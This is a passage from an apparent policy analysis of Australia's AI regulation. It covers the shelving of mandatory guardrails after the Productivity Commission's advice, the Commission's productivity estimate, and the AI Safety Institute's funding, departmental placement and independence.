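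The senators encountered a lack of transparency themselves when they questioned Google and Meta. The committee asked Google which of 28 Google products and services had supplied user data for training AI. Google answered that it trained its models only on publicly available data, and referred the committee to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not say whether it had used private messages from Messenger or WhatsApp. The committee also cited Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 49 points out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

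A job applicant is unlikely to get answers from these companies if a Senate committee cannot, although most of this evidence is about the data used to train general-purpose models, and she needs to know how often one particular tool rejects women. The committee also recommended a right to request meaningful information about how largely automated decisions with serious effects are made. This narrower reform might give her part of what she needs, and Parliament could add it to privacy law without passing an AI Act. But she would still have to find the problem herself, whereas the guardrails would have made the developer look for it.

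### The limits of voluntary standards

A company that tests its AI carefully competes with companies that don't, and customers usually can't tell the difference. Voluntary standards therefore appeal most to companies that were already careful. Kok-Leong Ong, a professor of business analytics, warned in RMIT's *Will new AI Safety Standards actually keep us safe?* that some companies might choose which voluntary safeguards to apply. But he also thought mandatory rules might just add red tape.

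The Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey of Australian organisations, found that they had adopted an average of only 12 out of 38 responsible AI practices, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department released this figure on the same day as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, so it does not measure the standard's effect. But Australia introduced voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, and five years later most of the practices were still not in general use.

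Much of the public doubts that companies will restrain themselves. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a survey of 2,010 adults by the polling firm Talbot Mills in January 2026. In the survey, 62% said AI developers were more likely to be "pursuing profits at any cost", while 28% said they were probably working hard on ethics and guardrails. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly warned that the lack of guardrails put young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech", according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

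### Trust and adoption

Husic also argued that rules would be good for business. According to *Labor Considers an Artificial Intelligence Act*, he said when he released the ten guardrails that "we need more people to use AI" and that this meant building trust. His argument holds only if Australians distrust AI, their distrust keeps them from using it, and binding rules would make them trust it more.

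Surveys show that many Australians distrust AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that only 36% of Australians were willing to trust a range of AI applications. Australians were also less likely than people in any other country surveyed to think the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. In the Lowy Institute's 2026 poll, 64% said the risks outweighed the benefits, up 12 points since 2024.

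The effect on adoption is less clear. When Noetel and colleagues asked what stops people using AI, 57% mentioned privacy and 32% chose "I don't trust the companies making AI". But Gillespie and colleagues found that half of Australians used AI regularly, while only 36% were willing to trust it. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it, though they might use it more, or for more important things, if they trusted it.

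It is harder still to establish whether rules would raise trust, because the surveys only record people's predictions of their own reactions. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances. Their examples included following international standards and monitoring accuracy, which a company can do without a law. Noetel described stronger measures, including mandatory safety testing for frontier systems and independent audits, and reported that nine in ten people said such safeguards would increase their trust. But a new law might have little effect on trust if nobody hears about it, and 90% of the Australians in Gillespie and colleagues' study were unaware of any existing law or policy on AI.

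The answers also depend on the choices offered. The Safe AI Campaign asked people to choose between three approaches:

| Option offered | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation" | 28% | 36% |
| "A balanced approach", with clear rules that still allow innovation | 61% | 53% |
| "Minimal rules", regulating only if issues arise | 4% | 5% |

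When the pollsters required people who chose the balanced option to pick a side, support for strict rules rose to 69% in January. The balanced option is worded so agreeably that both supporters and opponents of an AI Act could say it describes their position. The poll is good evidence that few Australians want to leave AI to the market, but it doesn't show that they prefer a new Act to better enforcement of existing laws.

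Surveys also tend to leave out the downsides of regulation. In a comment on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about an earlier round of Noetel's survey, one of the researchers said they didn't know whether making the trade-offs clearer would have changed people's answers. The 2025 round did include a trade-off, and 80% said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

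### Overreach, duplication and the EU's AI Act

The Financial Services Council told the Senate inquiry that AI companies should not be "unduly burdened with red tape", especially in industries that already had their own rules. Supporters reply that the guardrails would not affect low-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models complained about the cost, and the committee answered that anyone with the resources to build such a model could afford to comply. This is a good answer to Google, but it is less convincing for a small company that adapts an open model and may therefore count as a developer.

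The objection that mandatory guardrails would duplicate existing law is stronger. The broadcaster SBS and the technology industry group DIGI pointed out that existing laws already cover many uses of AI. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted to adapt those laws first and then regulate any remaining gaps. Supporters of the guardrails accept that discrimination law applies to a hiring tool, but they argue that many laws assume a human made the decision, which leaves the responsibility of developers and deployers unclear.

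The committee shared the department's worry that amending laws one at a time would produce inconsistent rules, and added that Parliament would have to keep updating many Acts as the technology changed. It conceded that an AI Act might duplicate some existing law and asked the government to keep this to a minimum.

Some submissions questioned the EU's AI Act as a model. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the Act overlapped with European privacy law and could give businesses two sets of similar duties. Supporters favoured particular features of the Act. The Human Rights Law Centre, for instance, liked its requirement that developers and deployers keep detailed documentation. The committee saw value in consistency with jurisdictions such as the EU, Canada, Britain and the United States because it wanted Australia's AI industry to develop in parallel with the major ones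 abroad.

This argument soon weakened. Canada's bill lapsed, and by the election campaign InnovationAus was reporting a retreat from regulation in the United States and the EU. Husic said he was still committed to the guardrails.

### Hiring tools or dangerous capabilities

Supporters of binding rules disagree about which danger matters most. Some worry mainly about AI in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, where it can already lead to unfair treatment. Digital Rights Watch asked the Senate inquiry to concentrate on present harms and human rights, and distrusted overseas industry leaders' descriptions of the risks. People with these concerns think the rules must cover the employer or bank that uses the system as well as the company that built it.

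Others worry mainly about the harm the most capable models could do, whoever uses them. Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023) criticised Husic for dismissing talk of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) listed cyberattacks, access to chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over advanced systems. A rule about using AI in hiring would not prevent these harms, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous whether or not employers also use it to screen job applicants.

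In *Mandatory Guardrails*, Good Ancestors, the charity that coordinated the 2025 letter, supported serious obligations for frontier developers but argued that one set of guardrails for every model, developer and deployer would regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, doubted that Australia should try to regulate a largely foreign industry at all. It told the Senate inquiry it would prefer an audit body that held companies to their own statements about their products.

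The letter of March 2025 kept the two camps together by asking for both guardrails and an institute. The institute was the easier request. Information Age reported that the Business Council of Australia had also called for one, while The Strategist expected an AI Act to have a "rocky political path" because American technology companies had already complained about it to President Trump. By the end of 2025 the campaigners had the institute but not the Act. Husic told ABC News (2026) that "we blinked in the face of Donald Trump".

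## The case for relying on existing laws, and the decision to set the guardrails aside

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails until Australia had found out how much of the problem its existing laws could handle. Husic's remark about blinking in the face of Trump leaves out this domestic advice.

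From the start, the Commission was looking for ways to increase growth, because Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked it in December 2024 for reforms that would raise productivity. Productivity had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than at any time in 60 years.

The Productivity Commission published an interim version of its advice on AI, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, in August 2025. The final version (Productivity Commission, 2025) followed on 19 December, as the lawyers Dawson and Amir (2026) note. By then the National AI Plan had been out for more than two weeks, so only the interim version could have influenced it.

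### Old harms by new means

The Productivity Commission started from the view that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, but AI lets them do it much more cheaply and on a larger scale. The Commission concluded that regulators should deal with the additional risk rather than treat each harm as a new problem.

If a harm is already illegal, a separate law about the tool may add little. The Commission therefore preferred technology-neutral law, which applies regardless of the tool used. A law against discrimination in hiring covers biased managers as well as biased software, whereas a law about AI in hiring would cover only the software. The AI law might also discourage employers from using software even where it is less biased than the manager.

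The Commission's best example is the law on sexual deepfakes. In 2024 Parliament amended the criminal code so that sharing sexual images of someone without consent is an offence whether the images are real or fake. Parliament was able to address a harm that AI had made common without having to decide what counts as high-risk AI.

The argument is weaker for the most dangerous uses. The Commission listed biological attacks and loss of control among the possible harms of AI, but most of its examples are about everyday uses. Releasing a pathogen is already a crime, but prosecuting the culprit afterwards would not undo the harm.

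### Finding the gaps first

The next step was a "gap analysis", a review of existing law to find harms it does not cover. The Productivity Commission wanted each agency to ask how people use AI in its field and whether this makes serious harm more likely. The agency would then consider who could reduce the risk, and whether existing law would be enough with better guidance or enforcement.

The Commission expected agencies to find four kinds of gap:

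| Gap | Example | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes | Technology-neutral law, if feasible |
| A law may not cover AI | The meaning of "manufacturer" in consumer law | Clarify the wording |
| A law covers AI, but AI makes breaches more likely | Fraud | Better enforcement or higher penalties |
| AI makes it harder to establish who is liable | A system whose workings nobody can see | Depends on the case |

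The Commission's reply in the last row is the least satisfying. ADM+S had told the Commission that AI's complexity and opacity made existing laws extremely difficult to apply, and that an overarching law would help. The Commission replied that the guardrails were too rigid, because they would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. That is probably true, but the reply doesn't identify what else would help a person harmed by an opaque system.

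The Commission wanted the government to consider AI-specific rules only if agencies could not adapt existing law and a technology-neutral law would not work either. It pointed out that Australia already has technology-specific rules for cars, which must meet design standards before anyone can import them. Supporters of the guardrails wanted something similar for high-risk AI, so the two sides disagreed less about whether a technology could ever need its own rules than about whether anyone had yet shown that AI did.

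In its interim report, the Productivity Commission concluded that the government should pause steps to mandate the guardrails until the reviews were complete. Some agencies had already started their reviews, and the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration had finished theirs. Both found that the law needed only fairly minor changes.

### The objections to the guardrails

The Productivity Commission liked the ten guardrails as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses without formal ways of managing risk, but it had three objections to making them compulsory.

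The Commission first complained that the proposal "ignored the role of existing regulation", which is too harsh, because all three of the industry department's legal routes allowed for existing laws. But the department had not checked the main Acts one by one before it proposed ten duties for all high-risk uses, and the Commission was right that this made duplication more likely.

The Commission also objected to treating every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk. Such a rule could have covered ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which many people use to draft emails. The objection is less persuasive to people who worry mainly about what the most capable models can do.

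Finally, the Commission said the guardrails would not directly prevent harm because they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping. A company could keep perfect records and still sell a biased hiring tool, especially since the department had not said what result a system needed to pass the tests. But the Commission accepted similar requirements in the rules for medical devices. Its real complaint seems to be that some industries would have to do the same paperwork twice.

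The Commission also found no common approach overseas for Australia to copy. It sorted the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, by whether they had passed AI-specific laws, and counted American states separately. Places with broad AI laws, mainly in the EU, produced about 35% of the group's economic output. Those with narrow laws produced 16%, and those with none produced 49%.

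### What businesses told the Commission

Business groups generally wanted to delay mandatory rules until the gap analyses were finished. The Productivity Commission lists the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers among them. In the Business Council's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, chief executive Bran Black called the Commission's approach a "sensible middle ground".

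Several companies complained about uncertainty as much as about the rules. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know whether the guardrails were still going ahead, when they would start and who in the supply chain would be liable. Montu, a healthcare company, feared that the government would restrict medical uses of AI without proper consultation, but it also said that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". The uncertainty persisted because the government had neither passed a law nor dropped the idea.

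The AIIA had urged the government in September 2024 to adopt the guardrails quickly. In 2025 it told the Commission that the unfinished process was making companies wait and dampening investment. It now supported using existing laws and confining any new ones to high-risk uses. The software industry group BSA (2025) praised the Commission's focus on new technology, but asked it to prioritise high-risk uses and set out clear roles in the AI supply chain. The industry department had tried to do both in 2024.

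Banks already have extensive legal duties, many of which apply when they use AI, and Westpac argued that overly burdensome new ones would hold back innovation. Many large companies also said they already followed practices similar to the guardrails. This weakens their complaint about the cost of compliance, though it suggests that a law would have changed less at those companies than its supporters hoped.

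The Commission cited studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as evidence that regulation can deter investment. They found that venture investment in European technology companies fell by 24% relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the global market fell by half. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term. The comparison with the guardrails is also loose, because the EU's law covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, while the guardrails would have applied only to high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

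Australian businesses also seemed to be taking up AI more slowly than businesses elsewhere. The Commission wasn't sure how much government policy contributed to this, and no guardrails were in force at the time.

### The $116 billion estimate

The Productivity Commission estimated that AI would probably raise Australia's multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over ten years. Multifactor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital combined. According to the Commission, a 2.3% rise would add about $116 billion to Australia's GDP.

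The Commission started from an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of its assumptions. Both calculations multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the productivity gain in that share.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
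| Productivity gain in that share | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The Commission first changed the share of tasks where AI pays for itself. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at 2022 prices. The Commission expected prices to keep falling. It assumed that half of AI use would involve custom tools, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would involve ready-made tools such as chatbots, profitable for 90%. The average is 70%, and 70% of 20% is 14%.

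The second change was to the gain on each task. Acemoglu and the Commission both assumed AI saves 21.5% of the labour. Labour accounts for about 53% of the value of output, so if AI saves labour alone, productivity rises by about 11.4%. But AI may save capital too. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, their employer also needs two fewer laptops and less office space. In such cases, productivity rises by the full 21.5%. The Commission assumed AI use would be split evenly between the two kinds, which gives 16.4%.

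To convert the 2.3% productivity gain into a GDP gain, the Commission divided it by labour's 53% share, which gives 4.3%. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is about $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. The Commission describes this as extra GDP "over the next decade", but the arithmetic gives the increase in one year's output once the gains have arrived, not a ten-year total.

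The result depends heavily on the 70% figure. With Acemoglu's 23% instead, the Commission's method gives only about $38 billion. The think tank Per Capita wrote in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) that the productivity benefits of AI "are not clear or guaranteed". But the Commission noted that most studies of individual tasks used earlier AI models, and some economists expect gains several times larger than 2.3%, so the estimate may well be too low.

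Whatever its accuracy, the $116 billion figure is an estimate of the difference between an economy that uses AI and one that doesn't. It is not the cost of the guardrails, which would not have banned AI. The Commission said it had not been able to estimate the effect of AI reforms directly.

To work out the cost of the guardrails, the Commission would have needed to know how much they would slow the use of AI. If they had reduced the 70% to 65%, Australia would have lost about $8 billion a year. If they had made people trust AI more and use it more, as Husic hoped, the gain would have been larger. The Commission gave no figure for either effect. Its estimate does show that a rule that seriously slowed the use of AI across the economy would be expensive, which is a good reason to draft such rules narrowly.

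### From a new minister to the National AI Plan

Ayres, who replaced Husic in May 2025, told a technology conference that the government was "going to take our time to work through" the regulation of AI, according to Startup Daily (2025). He also said that regulation had to be precise and able to address individual harms, a view close to the Commission's.

The Commission released its interim report shortly before Chalmers held the Economic Reform Roundtable in August 2025. Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* described the recommendations as likely to inform the discussion there. Chalmers was already calling for a "sensible middle path" on AI.

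On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, which helps businesses use AI, replaced the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance condensed the standard's ten guardrails into six practices and included templates that a small business could edit. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) lists the guidance among the government's measures to spread the use of AI and also among its measures to promote responsible practices.

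The plan followed on 2 December. In it, the government said it would build on existing legal frameworks so that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. It described those laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral", much as the Commission had. The word "guardrail" does not appear in the plan.

The government remained open to changing the law. It was considering restrictions on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, working to modernise the Privacy Act, and reviewing workplace law. It also said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if broader harms required more regulation.

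### What "set aside" means

Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote in the first sentence that Labor had "dumped" the guardrails, a stronger description than the "on hold" in the title. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, called the decision to set the guardrails aside "a major reversal". Weatherall had served on the government's expert group.

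In the same plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explicitly recorded that the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception to copyright, which would have let developers train AI on Australian works without permission, but it made no such statement about the guardrails.

In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) had another opportunity to make one, when it responded to the Senate committee that had called for an AI Act in November 2024. The government grouped the recommendations by theme and answered the ones on regulation together, without accepting or rejecting any of them. Elsewhere in the response, it stated plainly that it had accepted two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. On regulation, it repeated the plan's wording about established laws and added that the institute "will not be a regulator", but it did not mention the guardrails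 anywhere in the response.

The government therefore stopped pursuing the guardrails and chose a different approach. It did not formally withdraw them in either the plan or the response. It had published only a proposals paper, so there was no bill to withdraw.

Businesses had no new duties, just as if the government had withdrawn the proposal, but a later minister could return to it without overturning a formal decision. Even the Productivity Commission, which welcomed the government's change of direction, accepted that ministers might reconsider the guardrails after the gap analyses and any resulting reforms.

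### Waiting for the reviews

By early 2026 the government was relying on existing laws, while regulators and the institute looked for gaps in them. The advantage is that Parliament can fix one problem without settling every argument about general-purpose models.

Critics doubted that existing law was good enough. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* reported that the Greens senator David Shoebridge called the government's approach "glib assurances". IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* pointed out that the plan contained no specific guidance on how privacy, discrimination and consumer law would apply to several common business uses of AI. The omission was awkward for the government because greater certainty was one of its main promises to businesses.

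A more serious worry is that a gap analysis can delay action indefinitely. AI keeps changing, so there is always something new to review, and a minister who doesn't want to legislate can keep waiting for the next report. In The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, critics of the pause accepted that gap analyses were important but warned that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm.

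The completed reviews give this worry some support. The Therapeutic Goods Administration said many of its findings needed further review or consultation, and proposed consulting more during 2025 and 2026. The Treasury reviewed consumer law and found minor points to clarify. The government then promised to consult the states and make the changes "when appropriate".

The reviews found little to fix, which is a fair argument for relying on existing law. But the Therapeutic Goods Administration looked mainly at its own Act, and the Commission wanted every review to consider specific uses of AI. A review of this kind could easily miss a danger that comes from a powerful model itself, because the model's developer may not fall under any one regulator. The institute was meant to watch for such dangers, but it could only advise.

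The law could have been reviewed without stopping work on the guardrails. The Human Technology Institute had proposed a quick, high-level gap analysis that would run in parallel with that work. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* also supported the gap analyses without supporting a pause on the guardrails, although it opposed a comprehensive AI Act.

The Productivity Commission answered that nobody could know how the guardrails would fit with other laws until the reviews were done. This is a good reason not to bring the guardrails into force before then, but a weaker reason to stop drafting them, since officials could have revised a draft as the results came in. The Commission called the reviews urgent and wanted any that had not begun to start immediately, but neither the Commission nor the government, in its plan, set a date for them to finish.

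## The institute's funding and its place in the industry department

When Tim Ayres announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a journalist asked about its budget. Ayres (2025), in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, left the figure to the treasurer and the finance minister but promised that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly". The budget mattered because the government was about to rely on existing laws and expected the institute to help find gaps in them.

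### A$29.9 million over four years

A week later, the government put the figure at A$29.9 million in the National AI Plan. The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, the budget update of December 2025, lists $29.8 million over four years, followed by $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the update's yearly figures, rounded to the nearest $100,000, add up to $29.9 million, while the more exact figures in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026) add up to $29,848,000.

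| Financial year (July to June) | Funding (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3,587,000 |
| 2026–27 | 10,526,000 |
| 2027–28 | 7,754,000 |
| 2028–29 | 7,981,000 |
| Four-year total | 29,848,000 |
| Each year from 2029–30 | about 7,900,000 |

The institute's funding averages about $7.5 million a year. That slightly understates its normal budget, because nearly five months of the first year had passed before Ayres announced the institute. The average over the three full years is about $8.8 million.

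Some news reports gave other sums. For example, iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* put the funding at almost $30 million a year, about four times the real figure.

Funding peaks in 2026–27 and then falls by about a quarter. Some of the peak may be for buying computer systems for testing, in which case the fall need not mean fewer staff. But if testing becomes more expensive as models improve, the institute will have to do it with less money.

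Australian budget papers separate what a department spends on its own operations from what it pays out on the government's behalf, such as grants. All of the institute's money is for operations. It can pay for staff, equipment and perhaps some commissioned research, but it does not include a grants program for university researchers.

Treasurer Jim Chalmers presented the next full budget on 12 May 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) listed its new spending since the December update, and none of it was for the institute, so the December figures still applied.

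The same budget offered up to $70 million in "AI Accelerator" grants to help companies and researchers develop AI products, more than twice the institute's four-year total. Even so, AIIA's *Federal Budget Analysis 2026/27* (2026) called the grants modest and criticised Chalmers for mentioning AI only once in his speech. The comparison suggests that ministers found it easier to add money for developing AI than for checking it, but it doesn't prove that the institute has too little, because subsidising products and testing models are different jobs with different costs.

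### What it means to be a branch of a department

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in its job advertisement for the institute's general manager that the institute "is not a regulator, and it is not a statutory body". The general manager's position isn't statutory either, so no Act sets out its powers or protects the person who holds it.

The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. In the planning papers, officials graded its general manager as a Band 1 senior executive, the lowest of the three senior grades in the Australian public service. The general manager answers to the head of the division, who works under the secretary, the department's most senior official. The secretary answers to Ayres, the minister. A warning about a dangerous model could reach Ayres quickly, but it would ordinarily pass through several other officials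 first.

The institute's staff are public servants. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Ayres in its planning advice, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), that it would hire them through its usual procedures and hold them to the usual rules on security and conflicts of interest. Those rules matter because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Public servants also can't decide for themselves to publish what they learn at work.

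A minister can redirect the institute fairly easily. If its staff planned to spend six months testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons, the minister could ask the department to have them study chatbots in small businesses instead, and no Act governing the institute would require him to tell Parliament. But he could not order the department to dismiss a particular researcher, because Australian law keeps ministers out of decisions about individual public servants.

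The institute's budget has little legal protection. Parliament votes money for the running costs of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources as a whole, and the institute has no line of its own in the bill. The department's budget tables list that money under a single heading, which begins "Support economic growth, productivity and job creation". The department could spend less than planned on the institute without a new law, and a later government could close the branch in an internal reorganisation.

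An Act would make the institute harder to close but wouldn't guarantee its funding, because governments can cut the budgets of statutory bodies too. The institute's best protection is that its $7.9 million a year is ongoing. Unlike the funding for many government programs, it continues without ministers having to renew it.

The institute also has no legal right to publish. The ministers had promised that it would publish research, but no Act specifies what it must release or when. The department released the planning papers in July 2026 only because somebody had made a freedom-of-information request, and officials first removed passages on grounds that included cabinet confidentiality, national security and internal deliberation. Some of those grounds would be good reasons to withhold a test result, particularly one that explained how to misuse a model. But the department would make that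 decision, even when the result was awkward for the government.

### Setting it up

The planning papers describe a quick start. Officials supplied a draft media release and talking points at the request of Ayres's office on 20 and 21 November, a few days before the announcement. They told Ayres that planning for the institute's structure, recruitment and computer systems was well advanced. Yet the tasks for the first week included creating a project board, appointing a project team and writing the establishment plan.

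The Department of Industry, Science and Resources already did some monitoring of AI risks and harms and worked with safety institutes abroad, but it had much less ability to test frontier models itself. It planned to start bringing in technical and other staff in December, giving priority to people who could assess frontier models, while it bought and installed the computer systems they needed. Officials warned that hiring and procurement would take several months and would slow down over the summer holidays. Ayres had told journalists that he expected the institute to be "up and running early in 2026", but that timing fit only its other work. Officials expected in-house testing of frontier models, its most difficult task, to be working by 30 April 2026.

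By February the department had settled on four teams. One would look for new risks, one would test models, one would advise agencies and deal with outside experts and the intelligence agencies, and one would handle requests from regulators and follow up on what they did.

The department made these decisions before the institute had a permanent head. It had advertised for someone who knew frontier AI and safety research well, could deal with ministers and intelligence agencies, and understood Australian regulation. It welcomed applicants from industry, startups and universities. Few people have all of the experience required, and AI companies can pay them much more than a post at the lowest senior grade does.

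Kate Conroy became general manager in May 2026. She is a philosopher and an air force reservist, according to the ADM+S Centre. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*, an article for the news agency AAP, that Conroy had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. Conroy told a forum that she planned to address both the harms already affecting Australians, especially marginalised people, and the risks of frontier models.

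The government did not publicly announce Conroy's appointment. David Pocock, the independent senator who had asked for a guardrails bill in 2024, asked why at Senate estimates, where senators question ministers and officials about spending. The hearing was on 2 June (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, *Estimates*, 2026). Departments don't usually announce new branch heads like Conroy, but the lack of an announcement was odd because two ministers had launched the institute she heads at a press conference.

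In its May budget statement, the department said it was still "progressing the establishment" of the institute. In June, Ayres told senators that the institute was recruiting more staff.

The budget papers give some idea of how many people the institute can afford. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected an average of 3,296 staff in 2026–27, 49 fewer than the year before, and about $730 million in running costs. That is roughly $220,000 per employee, including salaries, offices and equipment. At that rate, the institute's $7.9 million a year would pay for about 35 people. This is an estimate, and the actual number could well be lower because AI specialists and the computing power they need are expensive.

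### Whether it is big enough

In late 2025 Good Ancestors, the charity that had coordinated the open letter calling for an institute, asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy what would attract them to a job at the institute and what would put them off. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), more than half said they would not work there if the institute had less than $10 million a year in funding.

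By that standard the institute has enough money in only one of its first four years, 2026–27. But the survey result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Good Ancestors had campaigned for the institute and potential staff have an obvious reason to want it well funded. It is also easy to call something a deal breaker in a survey, and an applicant with a real offer would probably care more about the salary, the colleagues and the chance to test important models than about the total budget.

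The survey's more worrying result for the department was that 90 per cent of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker. More money would not solve this, and the department was planning to use its standard hiring procedures and the government's standard rules for buying technology. Those rules exist for good reasons, such as preventing favouritism, but a researcher who is used to renting computing power in an afternoon may not want to wait months for it.

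The respondents were more positive about Australia's place in the world. About 68% said the chance to build strong international connections would attract them or people like them. Most (58%) wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias, while 31% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks and 11% wanted it to cover only the broader problems. Conroy plans to cover both, as the majority wanted, although this will stretch a small staff. Some of the published percentages are impossible with 139 answers, so not everyone seems to have answered every question.

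At the June hearing, Pocock compared the institute with those in Britain and Canada, and Dudley-Nicholson gave the figures. The British institute has $120 million a year, about 16 times Australia's average. Canada's has $50 million over five years, or about $10 million a year, about a third more than Australia's average.

Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia, so it spends roughly six times as much per person, a smaller gap than in total spending. Spending per person may be the wrong comparison, though, because testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same in Canberra as in London, whatever the population. A small country therefore has to spend more per person to do the same tests, or rely on tests by others.

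In April 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, called for a much larger institute. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she argued that Britain's institute gets early access to new models because of its funding, and that it had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model while Australia's had not. She proposed spending up to $100 million a year, which she called "a rounding error" in a $735 billion budget, and thought this could make Australia a leader in a growing industry.

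Chaney is probably right that money helps, because a company has little reason to share an unreleased model with people who lack the skills or equipment to test it. But Britain also started two years earlier and had time to build relationships with the developers, which more money would not immediately give Australia. The institute also had trouble filling its first positions, so it might have trouble spending $100 million well. A gradual increase, tied to the testing it could do, would be easier to defend than a thirteenfold increase all at once.

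Ayres told the senators that the institute had received a "substantial investment" and would "evolve over time". He may have meant that its budget would grow, but the budget papers so far show a smaller amount for every year after 2026–27.

### Close to ministers and close to industry

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the institute, also promotes the AI industry. Its job is to help businesses grow, and it wrote the National AI Plan partly to attract investment. In March 2026 it released its expectations for data centres, which it hoped would encourage investment as well as protect the public interest. Its May budget statement listed progress on the institute alongside agreements the government had signed with Anthropic and Microsoft. The institute's general manager also has to help carry out the National AI Plan. The advertisement for the job described the plan's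 aim as making Australia one of the global leaders in "developing and adopting AI technologies".

These goals could conflict. For example, the institute might find a serious flaw in a model while the department is negotiating with the model's developer over a new data centre. Even if nobody suppressed the finding, a manager might ask for another round of tests, or an official might soften a sentence, and the warning could come out a month late.

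The National AI Centre was part of CSIRO, the national science agency, until the 2024 budget moved it into the industry department with $21.6 million over four years, InnovationAus reported. That is about $5.4 million a year to help businesses use AI. Under the planning papers, the centre is also the main channel for passing the institute's findings to industry and the public, and the institute doesn't offer public advice of its own.

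This arrangement has practical advantages. The centre already has contacts with businesses and experience in writing for them, so a small group of technical staff need not spend its time running a website and answering enquiries. A shop owner is also more likely to read a short guide from the centre than a technical report. However, the centre will often be explaining the risks of AI to businesses that it also encourages to adopt it. It may explain them well, but its role in promoting adoption gives it a reason to be reassuring.

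Being inside the department also helps the institute advise the government. Its staff can comment on a policy while ministers are still deciding, and can see confidential material that the government would hesitate to give an outside body. They can also work with the intelligence agencies, which matters if a model could help someone attack a power grid.

Ayres defended the arrangement in June by pointing out that Britain and Canada had also put their institutes inside departments. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a departmental institute can't be taken seriously. Chaney, who wanted a bigger institute, said the developers she had spoken to respected the British one. But Britain's institute has far more money and more experience, so its reputation doesn't show that a small Australian branch will withstand pressure equally well.

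Ayres also said he had "no apprehensions" about the department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice", a traditional phrase for what public servants owe ministers. Even if he is right, he answered only part of the worry, because regulators and the public also need to see the institute's findings. The institute could frankly warn him that a model was dangerous, but a hospital considering that model might never hear about the warning.

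The government could deal with much of this without legislation. It could promise to publish the institute's test results within a fixed time, unless there was a security reason to withhold them, and let the institute release them under its own name. A later minister could break the promise, but would have to do so openly.

### The Office of AI

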